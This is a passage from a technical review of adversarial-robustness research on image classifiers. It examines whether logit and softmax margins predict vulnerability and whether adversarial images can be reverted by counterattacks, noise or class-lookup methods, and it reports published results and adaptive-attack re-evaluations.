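For 30 of the 32 main networks, the logit margin predicts well which clean images are vulnerable. It is less reliable as a detector, because a cut-off that catches 95% of the vulnerable images also flags between an eighth and a third of the others. The correlation did not depend on how robust the network was. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.75 for a network with 37% robust accuracy and 0.73 for one with 68%.

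The cut-offs varied widely between networks. To catch 95% of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images at the same radius, one network needed a cut-off of 1.20 logits and another 11.04. If only the top two classes have sizeable probability, those cut-offs correspond to softmax gaps of 0.54 and 0.99997. On the second network, an image can have a softmax gap close to 1 and still be vulnerable. A defender would therefore have to set the cut-off separately for each network, by attacking a sample of images. Ngnawé and colleagues found that 500 images were enough to estimate a network's robust accuracy closely from logit margins, except on the two networks with weak correlations.

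### Two exceptions and a learned substitute

DI0 and XU80 are WideResNets, a common type of network, and both were trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. That may be related to their weak correlations, but a network trained for Euclidean robustness with the same method as DI0 reached a correlation of 0.66.

Unequal spacing between the last layer's weight vectors explains little of the weak correlation between the logit margin and an image's distance to the decision boundary. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.45 for XU80. Most of the distortion must therefore arise earlier, between the image and the features.

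A network's features can hold information about distance to the boundary even when its logit margin is a poor measure of it. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to predict an image's input margin from its features, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had already estimated. The network's output, which they call a *pseudo-margin*, raised the correlation to 0.57 for DI0 and 0.62 for XU80, and the AUROC to 0.88 and 0.94. The false positive rate fell from 83% to 51% and 33%. Both networks still ranked behind nearly all the others, and the method requires thousands of attacks before a defender can use it.

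### Confidence on ordinary networks

Most reversal experiments used ordinary networks, which Ngnawé and colleagues left out. They argue that input margins may not be meaningful for such networks because nearly every image is vulnerable. At 8/255, there would be few invulnerable images to distinguish from the vulnerable ones. But the distance to the decision boundary still differs from image to image, and it could still correlate with the output margin.

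In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) trained standard CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks and measured the smallest FGSM step that changed each image's class. They counted images as attackable if the step was below 0.05 and robust if it was above 0.39. This is a crude measure of distance because FGSM searches in only one direction, but it ranked images much as stronger attacks did. Its Spearman rank correlation was 0.84 to 0.95 with PGD and 0.82 to 0.95 with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

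They compared a WideResNet's confidence with a learned detector as ways of finding these images. The detector was trained on the features of three other networks, without access to the WideResNet. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are correct with the share of wanted images that are flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Task on the WideResNet | Confidence | Learned detector |
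|---|---|---|
| Attackable, CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.683 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.435 |
| Robust, CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.385 |

Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to the boundary. Their results support this for robust images on CIFAR-100, where confidence performed very badly. On CIFAR-10, however, confidence slightly outperformed the learned detector at both tasks. The detector most clearly outperformed confidence on images that were attackable or robust on all four networks, which it was designed to detect, but a defender who wants to revert an image needs to know about one particular network.

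F1 scores are also hard to interpret here because they depend on how common attackable images are. If a share p of images is attackable, a detector that flags everything scores 2p/(1 + p), so a score of 0.845 would require no skill if about 73% of images were attackable. AUROC doesn't depend on this share. The F1 scores therefore can't be compared with the AUROC scores of Ngnawé and colleagues, and they don't show whether ordinary networks are less margin-consistent than robust ones.

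Two other studies measured how often an image keeps its class under changes not designed to fool the network. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) estimated the share of noisy copies of an image that keep its class, and found that the softmax probability was a poor estimate of that share on standard networks. Estimates that divided each logit difference by its gradient were much more accurate, as the linear formula for distance would suggest. The paper also proved that softmax can match the estimated share in a linear classifier, but only if all the boundaries are equally steep and at right angles to one another. These results concern the value of the softmax probability, which can be wrong for every image and still put the images in the right order.

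Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression, and counted how many left the predicted class unchanged. Across ordinary networks on four datasets, the Spearman correlation between this count and the logit margin ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, with a mean of 0.55. The predicted class changed mostly on images with small margins.

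Kalita and Singh's measurements also help to explain why. On convolutional networks, how far the six changes moved an image's logits was almost unrelated to its logit margin (a Spearman correlation of −0.02). Images with large margins were about as sensitive as the others, so their larger margins usually protected them. Margins rank images well under this condition, but Kalita and Singh established it only for mild, natural changes. An attack searches for the direction in which the class changes fastest, and sensitivity in that direction may vary much more between images.

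Even among mild changes to an image, direction strongly affects whether the prediction changes. JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images about half as far as a brightness change did, yet it changed 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for the brightness change. The number of mild changes that leave an image's prediction the same therefore does not measure its input margin.

Kalita and Singh also derived a guarantee from the margin. They measured how far the six changes moved the logits of a separate set of images, then set a margin cut-off high enough that at most 5% of new images should both exceed it and change class under any of the six. In 84 runs, the actual rate never exceeded 0.3%. However, the cut-off was often too strict to be useful. For transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, 63.5% of images exceeded it, but for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 only 1.2% did. The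 guarantee also holds only if new images resemble those used to set the cut-off, so it does not apply to adversarial images.

A large margin can also coexist with steep changes nearby. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that for any margin and any slope, some classifier has an input with at least that margin and, close to it, a slope at least that steep. The proof constructs such a classifier, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. A steep slope also doesn't by itself mean that a boundary is nearby, since the logits might be changing in favour of the class already ahead.

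Later work has used margins in new ways but has not repeated the original measurement on ordinary networks. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours and reported Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. Those correlations measure how well features and logits align, and the study did not use attacks to measure the distance to the boundary. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) used a margin-based score from a 10-step attack to rank 42 image encoders by how much further their accuracy fell under 100 steps. The score had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with that further drop, while the share of images that survived the 10-step attack barely predicted it (0.06). However, this result is about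 ranking whole networks, and a defender needs to rank images within a single network.

### The missing measurement on adversarial inputs

All these correlations come from clean images. No study appears to have measured the correlation between logit margin and input margin on adversarial images, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially crafted inputs to future research.

On most networks, 99% of the adversarial images that FAB produced had logit margins below 0.2, far under the cut-off for vulnerable images, so the cut-off would flag nearly all of them. But FAB searches for points on the boundary, so small margins are expected, and the result may not hold for PGD examples.

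There is some reason to doubt that the relationship carries over to attacked images. Kalita and Singh attacked fourteen ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at 8/255. When a clean image was paired with an attacked one, the attacked image had the higher confidence about 98% of the time. Yet attacked images tended to change class under more of the six mild changes, with an AUROC of 0.71. A rule learned from clean images, that higher confidence means a more stable class, would rank many of these pairs in the wrong order. This comparison mixes clean and attacked images, so the rule could still hold among attacked images alone.

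Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, covered small parts of CIFAR-10 images one after another and found that the network's confidence was much less stable on adversarial images than on clean ones. They attribute this to adversarial images being close to the decision boundary, but did not measure that distance.

A likely cause is that PGD moves an image in directions that quickly raise the wrong class's logit relative to the original class's, so the logits probably change quickly along the way back too. The same logit margin would then correspond to a shorter distance on an adversarial image than on a clean one. The margin would still rank adversarial images correctly if this shortening were the same for all of them, but variation between images would make the ranking less accurate.

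Even a strong correlation on adversarial images would only partly address reversal, because the nearest other class may not be the original one. A direct test would take adversarial images from a single attack on an ordinary network, measure each image's distance to its original class and to the nearest boundary, and correlate both distances with the softmax gap and the logit margin. An experimenter who kept the clean images could measure these distances with existing attacks, using a targeted attack to find the distance to the original class. If the logit margin ranked adversarial images badly, the same distances could be used to train a pseudo-margin for reversal.

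## Experiments that perturb the adversarial image a second time

Since 2018, several groups have perturbed adversarial images again and counted how many returned to their original class. Some used a second attack, some random noise, and others searched for a change that would restore the image. None published each example's softmax gap alongside its outcome, so their results give only indirect evidence about gaps. That evidence comes from comparing attacks that stop near the decision boundary with attacks that push past it, which usually leave larger gaps.

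### Five attacks on each other's examples

Worzyk and Kramer made 1,000 adversarial images with each of five attacks, then ran all five attacks on every set. They ran FGSM with the smallest step that worked, and BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack at the default settings of the CleverHans library. The other two were the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels by a large amount, and the virtual adversarial method (VATM), which looks for the direction that changes the output probabilities most. On MNIST, their network classified 98.82% of clean digits correctly. The table gives the percentage of adversarial digits that returned to the correct class.

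| Second attack | BIM examples | Carlini–Wagner examples | FGSM examples | JSMA examples | VATM examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 20.5 | 99.5 | 91.9 | 79.3 | 63.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 19.5 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 70.8 | 65.5 |
| FGSM | 22.1 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 74.2 | 68.9 |
| JSMA | 10.6 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| VATM | 5.0 | 54.3 | 48.1 | 44.6 | 36.8 |
| Mean | 15.5 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 56.2 | 49.1 |

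Carlini–Wagner examples returned to their original class most often and BIM examples least often. On CIFAR-10, the average return rates were 66.5% for Carlini–Wagner examples and 0.26% for BIM examples. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they were 73.5% and 0.91%. When Worzyk and Kramer used the Carlini–Wagner attack both times, 97.7% of the CIFAR-10 examples and 96.6% of the ImageNet examples returned.

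Many Carlini–Wagner examples reverted, probably because this attack makes the smallest changes to an image and so stops close to the original class. The perturbation sizes on MNIST fit this explanation. When the second attack was Carlini–Wagner, FGSM or JSMA, changing the class of an adversarial digit took a smaller perturbation, on average, than changing the class of a clean one, unless BIM had made the adversarial digit.

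The return rate for BIM examples on CIFAR-10 is far below the roughly 11% expected if the second attack had moved each image into a random one of the nine other classes. Most of the images must therefore have stayed in the wrong class or moved to a third one, but Worzyk and Kramer do not report how many did each. A move to a third class is likely because BIM keeps lowering the probability of the original class for as long as it runs, so the original class can end up less probable than several others.

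The choice of second attack matters as much as the choice of first. As the second attack, JSMA returned 10.8% of the digits to their original class on average, about what a random choice among the nine other digits would give. (JSMA normally steers an image towards a chosen class, so it may have aimed at random digits here.) For the same Carlini–Wagner examples, the return rate was 10.9% with JSMA and 99.6% with FGSM. An example's softmax gap is the same whichever attack comes second, so it can at best predict the result of one second attack.

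*Adversarials-1* (Worzyk, 2017) uses the same idea in a defence that detects adversarial images and identifies the attack that made them. Its abstract does not mention softmax values. Rottmann and colleagues describe this line of work as measuring how far the second attack moves the image, not how much it changes the probabilities. *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition* (Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer, 2020) extends the method to voice commands and identifies adversarial inputs with 99.9% accuracy in some cases.

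### Carlini–Wagner examples attacked again

Rottmann and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, with its confidence parameter set to zero, in the experiments that accompany their theorem. On a toy problem with two classes of points in a plane, the return rate rose towards 100% as they increased the first attack's iterations, up to 2,048. It rose similarly on CIFAR-10, where only five examples failed to return after 1,024 iterations. Three stayed in the wrong class and two moved to a third class.

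They then used 1,000 iterations for both attacks, with three versions of the attack that measure the size of a change differently:

| What the attack minimises | Returned on CIFAR-10 | Returned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels (ℓ0) | 4,994 of 5,000 (99.88%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 4,997 of 5,000 (99.94%) | 486 of 500 (97.2%) |
| Largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞) | 995 of 1,000 (99.5%) | 488 of 500 (97.6%) |

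The theorem does not guarantee that an adversarial image will revert when there are as many classes as in ImageNet. In the ImageNet experiments, the counterattack could move each image to any of 999 other classes, and it reached the correct one at least 97% of the time.

Changing the number of iterations is the closest these experiments come to varying the gap within a single attack. With more iterations, the adversarial examples lie nearer to the boundary, which should shrink the gap, and more of them return. But Rottmann and colleagues tracked distances, not gaps. The examples also lie nearer to the clean image, which may itself help them return.

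However, a gap near zero did not guarantee a return to the original class. When the attack on CIFAR-10 targeted a particular class, the return rate fell from 99.94% to 73.32%, probably because some of these examples stopped at the boundary with a third class. The gap is near zero at a boundary with either the original class or a third class, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

Raising the confidence parameter κ would be a better test, because it would increase the logit margin in known steps while keeping the attack, the network and the clean images the same. Rottmann and colleagues did not run this test, and no published study appears to have measured the return rate at several values of κ. If the return rate kept falling beyond κ = 5, the logit margin would grow as the rate fell, but the softmax gap would barely change.

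### What random noise undoes

The second perturbation can be random noise rather than another attack. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and then added random noise of up to the same size. They tested an ordinary network and 25 adversarially trained ones. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly by the ordinary network and by one trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training.

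| Attack | Ordinary, attacked | Ordinary, with noise | Robust, attacked | Robust, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 55.83 | 56.03 |
| C&W loss | 0.00 | 15.97 | 54.47 | 58.65 |
| DeepFool | 0.83 | 74.57 | 58.15 | 65.48 |
| FAB | 0.04 | 84.37 | 53.56 | 69.33 |
| Square | 0.39 | 56.41 | 59.45 | 67.79 |
| RayS | 0.04 | 79.15 | 59.69 | 71.29 |

On the ordinary network, noise restored most of the accuracy that FAB had removed and none of what PGD had removed. With noise, the network scored 84.37% on FAB images, not far below the 91.32% it scored on clean images with noise. The pattern was weaker on the robust network, where noise recovered about half of the accuracy lost to FAB and less than 1% of that lost to PGD.

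Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how close the examples are to the decision boundary. DeepFool and FAB are designed to stop near it. Square and RayS don't use the classifier's gradients and need thousands of queries per image, so they tend to stop at the first success. PGD uses the full perturbation it is allowed. Noise isn't aimed at the original class, so for it to revert the FAB and DeepFool examples, that class must fill a large part of the space around them.

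The C&W loss in the table uses Carlini and Wagner's idea of working on logits, but it differs from the minimum-distance attack that Rottmann and colleagues studied. It maximises the pairwise margin, the amount by which the best wrong class's logit exceeds the correct one's, within the allowed radius. This can push the image far past the decision boundary.

The results from Wu and colleagues do not fit neatly with the idea that larger margins make reversal harder. PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is nearly equal to the pairwise margin once one wrong class dominates, so PGD and the attack with the C&W loss have almost the same objective. Yet noise restored 15.97% accuracy after the C&W loss and none after PGD. Perhaps the search with the C&W loss worked less well and ended with smaller margins, or perhaps the margins were similar and something else made the PGD examples more stable.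 Wu and colleagues do not report the logits needed to check.

### Attack type and softmax gap

In all three sets of experiments, examples usually returned to their original class if the attack stopped at the boundary, but usually didn't if it pushed past it. We would expect this if small gaps predict reversal. But the attacks also differ in the size and direction of the change, in how many pixels they alter, and in whether the original class is still the runner-up. Any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

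Worzyk and Kramer's figures give an idea of how misleading a test that pools different attacks could be. With equal numbers of MNIST examples from their five attacks and FGSM as the counterattack, a score that only ranked the attacks by return rate would predict reversal with an AUROC of about 0.87, even though it couldn't distinguish between images made by the same attack. A softmax gap could reach a similar figure just by being small for some attacks and large for others. If the defender can already identify the attack, as Worzyk's method aims to do, the gap is useful only if it improves on the prediction made from the attack alone.

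Within a single attack, there is often too little variation to test whether the gap predicts reversion. Carlini–Wagner examples with κ = 0 all have gaps near zero, and almost all return to their original class. Of the 5,000 ℓ2 examples that Rottmann and colleagues made on CIFAR-10, three failed to return. With so few failures, an uninformative score could easily have an AUROC of 0.2 or 0.8 by chance. BIM examples on CIFAR-10 have the opposite problem, since almost none return.

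The JSMA and VATM examples on MNIST would be more useful because they include many successes and failures to compare. The FGSM counterattack reverted 74.2% of the JSMA examples and 68.9% of the VATM examples. Worzyk and Kramer recorded distances rather than softmax gaps, but an experimenter could record each example's gap before the counterattack and check whether the examples that reverted had smaller gaps.

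Published return rates for BIM vary widely, which is some evidence that the stopping point matters more than the choice of algorithm. But the networks and counterattacks also differed, so this evidence is weaker than a single experiment that changed only the stopping point.

### Attacking every class at once

Random noise did little against PGD, so Wu and colleagues looked for a better second perturbation. Their method, Hedge Defense, adds up the classifier's loss for every class and searches near the incoming image for the point where this sum is largest. It starts from random noise and takes 20 steps, keeping each pixel within 8/255 of its incoming value. It treats every input the same way, so it doesn't need a detector or a softmax cut-off.

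The argument for having the defender attack all classes together is that adversarial training stabilises the prediction of the correct class. The loss for that class should therefore change more slowly around an image (have a smaller local Lipschitz constant) than the loss for a wrong class. Under the defender's attack, the wrong class's loss should rise fastest, and the model should then predict the correct class.

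On the TRADES network, the wrong class generally had the larger local Lipschitz constant in images that Hedge Defense corrected, while the correct class generally had the larger constant in the few images whose correct predictions it spoiled. The relative slopes of the two classes are therefore associated with the outcome, and the softmax gap contains no information about slopes. But measuring them requires knowing the correct class, which a defender doesn't know. The comparison also leaves out the adversarial images that stayed wrong.

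The softmax function complicates the argument. For M classes, the derivative of the summed loss with respect to the logit z_k is

M · p_k − 1.

This is positive for any class with a probability above 1/M, and largest for the leading class. With two classes, the leading class always has a probability above 1/2, so every small step widens its lead. Hedge Defense could then reverse a wrong prediction only if the random start or an oversized step carried the image across the boundary. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with a two-class linear model, but that model uses raw scores without softmax.

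With ten classes, the result depends on how confident the wrong prediction is. If the wrong class has probability 0.999, its derivative is 8.99 and the other nine derivatives are all close to −1, so the search mostly reinforces the mistake. If the wrong class has probability 0.45 and the original class 0.40, their derivatives are 3.5 and 3.0. The search then favours both classes, and the original can overtake the wrong one if its logit responds more strongly to changes in the image.

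Wu and colleagues also offer an explanation that fits this calculation better. Maximising the summed loss is equivalent to moving the output as far as possible from a uniform distribution, in which all classes are equally likely. They suggest that adversarial examples often have low confidence, and that Hedge Defense moves them towards the sharper predictions typical of natural images. If so, the method should be more likely to revert examples with a small softmax gap. They did not test this by sorting their examples by gap.

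The results on the ordinary network are consistent with this. Hedge Defense did no better there than random noise, with accuracies within about 0.3 percentage points of each other for each of the nine attacks. PGD usually produces very confident mistakes on ordinary networks, and Hedge Defense corrected none of them.

Hedge Defense substantially improved the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network went from 66.16% to 72.66% under AutoAttack, and from 71.76% to 83.30% under Square alone. The best CIFAR-100 network went from 37.29% to 45.00% under AutoAttack, and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet went from 33.18% to 38.54% under 100-step PGD. Hedge Defense also made PGD the more damaging attack on the TRADES network, with accuracy of 58.99% compared with 69.98% under the C&W loss. Without the defence, the C&W loss had been slightly more damaging.

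### Attacks that take the second perturbation into account

Wu and colleagues generated their attacks against the undefended network, then applied Hedge Defense. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* tested an attacker who knows about the second perturbation. Each attack step included a shortened, five-step run of Hedge Defense. To get a usable gradient, the attack treated the defence as if it left the image unchanged, and it averaged over four runs to account for the random start. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 images for three adversarially trained networks.

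| No defence | Hedge Defense, unaware attack | Hedge Defense, aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% |
| 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% |

Hedge Defense's gains almost disappear, and the strongest of the three networks does slightly worse than with no defence. The defence also makes each prediction about 46 times slower. Wu and colleagues had reported that it withstood attacks that took it into account, but those attacks did not allow for its randomness.

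The aware attack searches for images that remain misclassified after the second perturbation, and it doesn't have to make the softmax gap large to find them. Even if a defender found that small gaps correlated with successful reversal under ordinary attacks, an attacker could search directly for small-gap images that don't revert.

Part of the original gain may come from how AutoAttack works. It returns the clean image when it fails, and it doesn't try to increase the confidence of a wrong prediction after finding one. Both behaviours make its output easier for a defence to handle. The re-evaluation illustrates this with a defence by Kang and colleagues, which adds a layer designed to settle into stable states. The underlying network had a robust accuracy of 53.9%. With the extra layer, its accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack images but only 52.2% on images from an attack that kept maximising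 the loss. The second attack differed from AutoAttack in both respects, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from confidence.

The re-evaluation also covered a defence by Alfarra and colleagues that widens the softmax gap on purpose. It takes two gradient steps that raise the classifier's confidence in whichever class it already predicts. Hedge Defense does the same when there are only two classes. Apart from rare numerical errors, the defence leaves every prediction as it was, right or wrong, so it changes the gap a great deal but reverts essentially no adversarial examples. Yet Alfarra and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 79.2%, because attacks that rely on the classifier's scores work poorly when every output is confident. Against RayS, which uses only the predicted label, the network scored 66.6% both with and without the defence.

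### Restoring the structure of natural images

Mao and colleagues' reverse attack restores the similarity between cropped and recoloured copies of an image, an objective that doesn't involve the classifier's outputs. To measure this similarity, they trained a small two-layer network on the features of an existing classifier, using only clean images. Over 40 steps, the defence lowers this network's *contrastive loss*, which is high when the copies don't resemble one another much more than they resemble other images. The defence may change each pixel by up to twice the attacker's limit.

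They applied it to networks that had already gone through adversarial training:

| Dataset | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 50 steps | 62.30% | 64.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 60.22% | 67.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 27.59% | 33.16% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | AutoAttack | 53.61% | 65.50% |
| ImageNet | C&W, 20 steps | 27.81% | 30.88% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain under PGD is less than a third of the gain under AutoAttack. The clean images that AutoAttack returns explain at least part of this difference.

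Even a successful reversal did not bring an image's features close to those of the clean image. Mao and colleagues compared features before and after the reverse attack for images that returned to their clean class. On average, the distance to the clean image's features fell by only about 10%. This was enough to change the class because an image only has to cross the decision boundary.

They also tested the trade-off they say the defence forces on an attacker. When the attacker put more weight on keeping the contrastive loss low, the defence helped less, but the attack on the class label weakened even more, so the attacker did best by ignoring the defence.

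*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* reached a different conclusion using an attack that passed through the whole defence, as in the test of Hedge Defense. The network scored 59.4% without the defence. With it, the network scored 63.9% against attacks prepared on the undefended network and 58.4% against the attack that passed through the defence. The defence made predictions take 407 times as long. The evaluation used batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence somewhat, although attacks prepared on the undefended network gave nearly the same results as in the original paper.

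Of the nine defences in the re-evaluation, four made the underlying network less robust, and the other five improved it slightly at most and required a lot of computation. Most of the adversarial examples that these defences reverted in their original tests therefore came from attackers who had not planned for a second perturbation.

### Deciding when to counterattack

Later work on CLIP uses a score based on the image's representation, rather than a softmax gap, to decide whether an image needs a second perturbation. CLIP's users can supply any list of classes, so the same image can have a large softmax gap with one list and a small gap with another. The representation-based score avoids this problem.

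*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* adds a small amount of random noise to the incoming image and measures the relative change in its representation, called τ. If τ is above a threshold, the method treats the image as clean and adds only the noise. Otherwise, it runs the counterattack. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* builds on this counterattack by using several views of the image to guide it.

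The threshold treats unusual stability under noise as the sign of an attack, which is surprising because earlier work had found that small noise affects adversarial images more than clean ones. For CLIP under PGD, small noise moved the representations of adversarial images less than those of clean images, and only stronger noise moved them a lot. The paper calls this "false stability". It fits the results of Wu and colleagues, whose PGD examples on an ordinary network withstood noise completely, while examples from attacks that stop at the boundary did not. How stable an adversarial image looks under noise may therefore depend mostly on how far the attack went past the boundary.

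A rule based on small softmax gaps would flag examples that only just crossed the decision boundary, but it would miss the confident PGD examples that the CLIP method is designed to catch. Neither rule ranks attacked images by how easily they revert. The threshold τ only determines whether the counterattack runs, and an attacker who knows τ could try to prevent the counterattack by finding an adversarial image whose representation moves more under noise.

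## Experiments that name the original class from the classifier's outputs

A defender can also infer the original class from the classifier's output without changing the adversarial image. The simplest methods use only the wrong label, while others use the ranking of the classes or all of the logits. Li and colleagues tested a method that uses only the wrong label, and their study includes the closest thing to a direct test of whether confident mistakes are harder to reverse.

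### A lookup table built from past attacks

Their method is Prediction Reversal from the Adversarial Class (PRAC). The defender first collects images and runs the attack on them, recording each image's softmax probabilities before the attack and its predicted class afterwards. For each adversarial class j, PRAC then averages the clean probabilities of all the collected images that ended up in j. With D classes and n_j such images, the score for original class k is

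score_j(k) = [ 1/D + Σ p(k | x) ] / (1 + n_j),

where the sum runs over the clean versions x of those images. The term 1/D acts like one extra image with equal probabilities for every class, so the scores exist even if no collected image ended up in j. When a new adversarial image arrives with label j, PRAC guesses the class with the highest score, or the five highest.

Suppose there are three classes, and the attack moved three of the collected images into class C. Their clean probabilities were:

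| Image | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 1.65 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Score | 0.496 | 0.333 | 0.171 |

Each score is the corresponding sum plus 1/3, all divided by 4. PRAC will output A for every new image with the label C. Counting original classes would give B, because the network had labelled two of the three images B, though with low confidence in both cases.

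With five guesses on a ResNet-50, the two rules found the original class of untargeted FGSM examples almost equally often (37.70% for PRAC and 37.65% for counting). PRAC found the true class more often (32.82% compared with 25.32%). Li and colleagues attribute this to classifiers often giving low probabilities to their wrong predictions, which therefore have less weight in PRAC's average.

PRAC ignores the new image's own probabilities. In the example, it returns A whether the image has a softmax gap of 0.01 or 0.99. A defender could at most use the gap to judge how far to trust the answer.

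In a first trial on MNIST, PRAC recovered the original class of 40.15% of untargeted FGSM examples, compared with 11.11% for a random choice among the nine other digits.

### Four attacks on scene classifiers

The main experiment used Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Li and colleagues built the lookup table from half of its 36,500 validation images and tested it on the other half. They attacked three networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) with DeepFool and three versions of FGSM. One was untargeted, one aimed at a random class and one aimed at the least likely class according to the network's output. Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class, note that this class is usually very unlike the true one.

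The table gives the percentage of examples for which PRAC named the original class, with the range across the three networks.

| Attack | First guess | Any of five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 15.48–18.68 | 38.12–44.48 |
| Untargeted FGSM | 15.80–16.30 | 37.34–37.70 |
| FGSM, least likely class | 5.99–6.13 | 17.92–18.22 |
| FGSM, random class | 0.15–0.31 | 1.37–1.47 |
| Guessing at random | 0.27 | 1.37 |

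(The text of the paper gives 0.10–0.17% for the first guess on random targets, but those are the classifiers' own accuracies.)

PRAC does no better than chance when the attacker picks the target class at random, because the wrong label then contains no information about the original class. An attacker who knows about the lookup table can defeat it this way, though a targeted attack usually has to change the image more than an untargeted one.

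Untargeted attacks are easier to reverse because they tend to end in a class that the network ranked high for the clean image. On ResNet-50, 41.10% of untargeted FGSM examples landed in the class ranked second for the clean image, and 73.87% landed in a class ranked second to fifth. For DeepFool, the figures were 65.79% and 92.10%, but these may come from a small sample, since the published shares for each rank from second to fifth are all multiples of 1/38.

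*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) supports the general pattern with a much larger count. They collected 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was among the top five classes for the clean image. When the clean image showed a dog or another canine, the wrong label was another canine 84.6% of the time. But ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so a canine label narrows the candidates for the original class without identifying it.

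Attacks on the least likely class probably send many kinds of scene to the same few targets, and the lookup table has only one first guess for each target. PRAC would achieve a rate of 6% if it were always right about 22 of the 365 scenes and always wrong about the rest.

### Requiring a more confident mistake

Li and colleagues then continued the untargeted FGSM attack on AlexNet until the wrong class had a probability of at least σ. The runner-up can then have a probability of at most 1 − σ, so the softmax gap is at least 2σ − 1.

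| Minimum probability | Smallest possible gap | First guess correct (%) | Any of five correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.80 | 37.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 10.34 | 24.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 9.52 | 23.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 8.77 | 22.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 8.29 | 21.59 |

Retrieval gets worse as the required confidence rises, as we would expect if large gaps made reversal harder. With 18,250 test images, the sampling error on each rate is only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the overall fall. But nearly three quarters of the fall in first-guess accuracy occurs when the first confidence requirement is introduced. Raising the requirement from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers accuracy by only another two points.

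Li and colleagues suggest that the attack switches to a different wrong class when the usual one can't reach the required probability, and that this makes the lookup table less informative. Without a required minimum, the wrong class had an average probability of 0.48. They did not publish how often the attack produced each wrong class at each setting, so their explanation remains untested. Reaching a higher probability probably also took larger changes to the images, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

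The result compares whole sets of examples made under different rules, using one attack on one network. It does not show that, among examples made under the same rule, those with larger gaps are harder to reverse. They could even be easier to reverse. An image that moves easily into its usual wrong class might end with a large gap and an original class that is easy to guess. One that moves into an unusual class might end with a small gap and an original class that the table gets wrong. Li and colleagues could have checked this by grouping the unrestricted attack's examples by gap and comparing PRAC's accuracy across the groups.

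### Is the original class the runner-up?

A defender could guess that the original class has the second-highest logit. If the guess is right, the logit margin equals the pairwise margin, so the softmax gap measures the wrong class's lead over the original. Otherwise, the gap is between two wrong classes.

Li and colleagues did not report how often the original class came second, but they did report how often the true class was among the classifier's top five on attacked images. For ResNet-50, the percentages were:

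| Attack | True class on top | True class in the classifier's top five | True class among PRAC's five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 42.54 | 82.59 | 36.48 |
| Untargeted FGSM | 16.72 | 64.06 | 32.82 |
| FGSM, random class | 0.10 | 9.30 | 1.34 |
| FGSM, least likely class | 0.01 | 0.70 | 15.42 |

The classifier's top-five result counts images for which it still ranks the true class first after the attack, and those need no reversal. Even without them, the true class is ranked second to fifth for 47.34% of all untargeted FGSM examples, which beats PRAC with one fewer guess. For attacks that target the least likely class, the classifier's ranking is almost useless and PRAC does far better. A defender would therefore need to know the type of attack to choose between the two.

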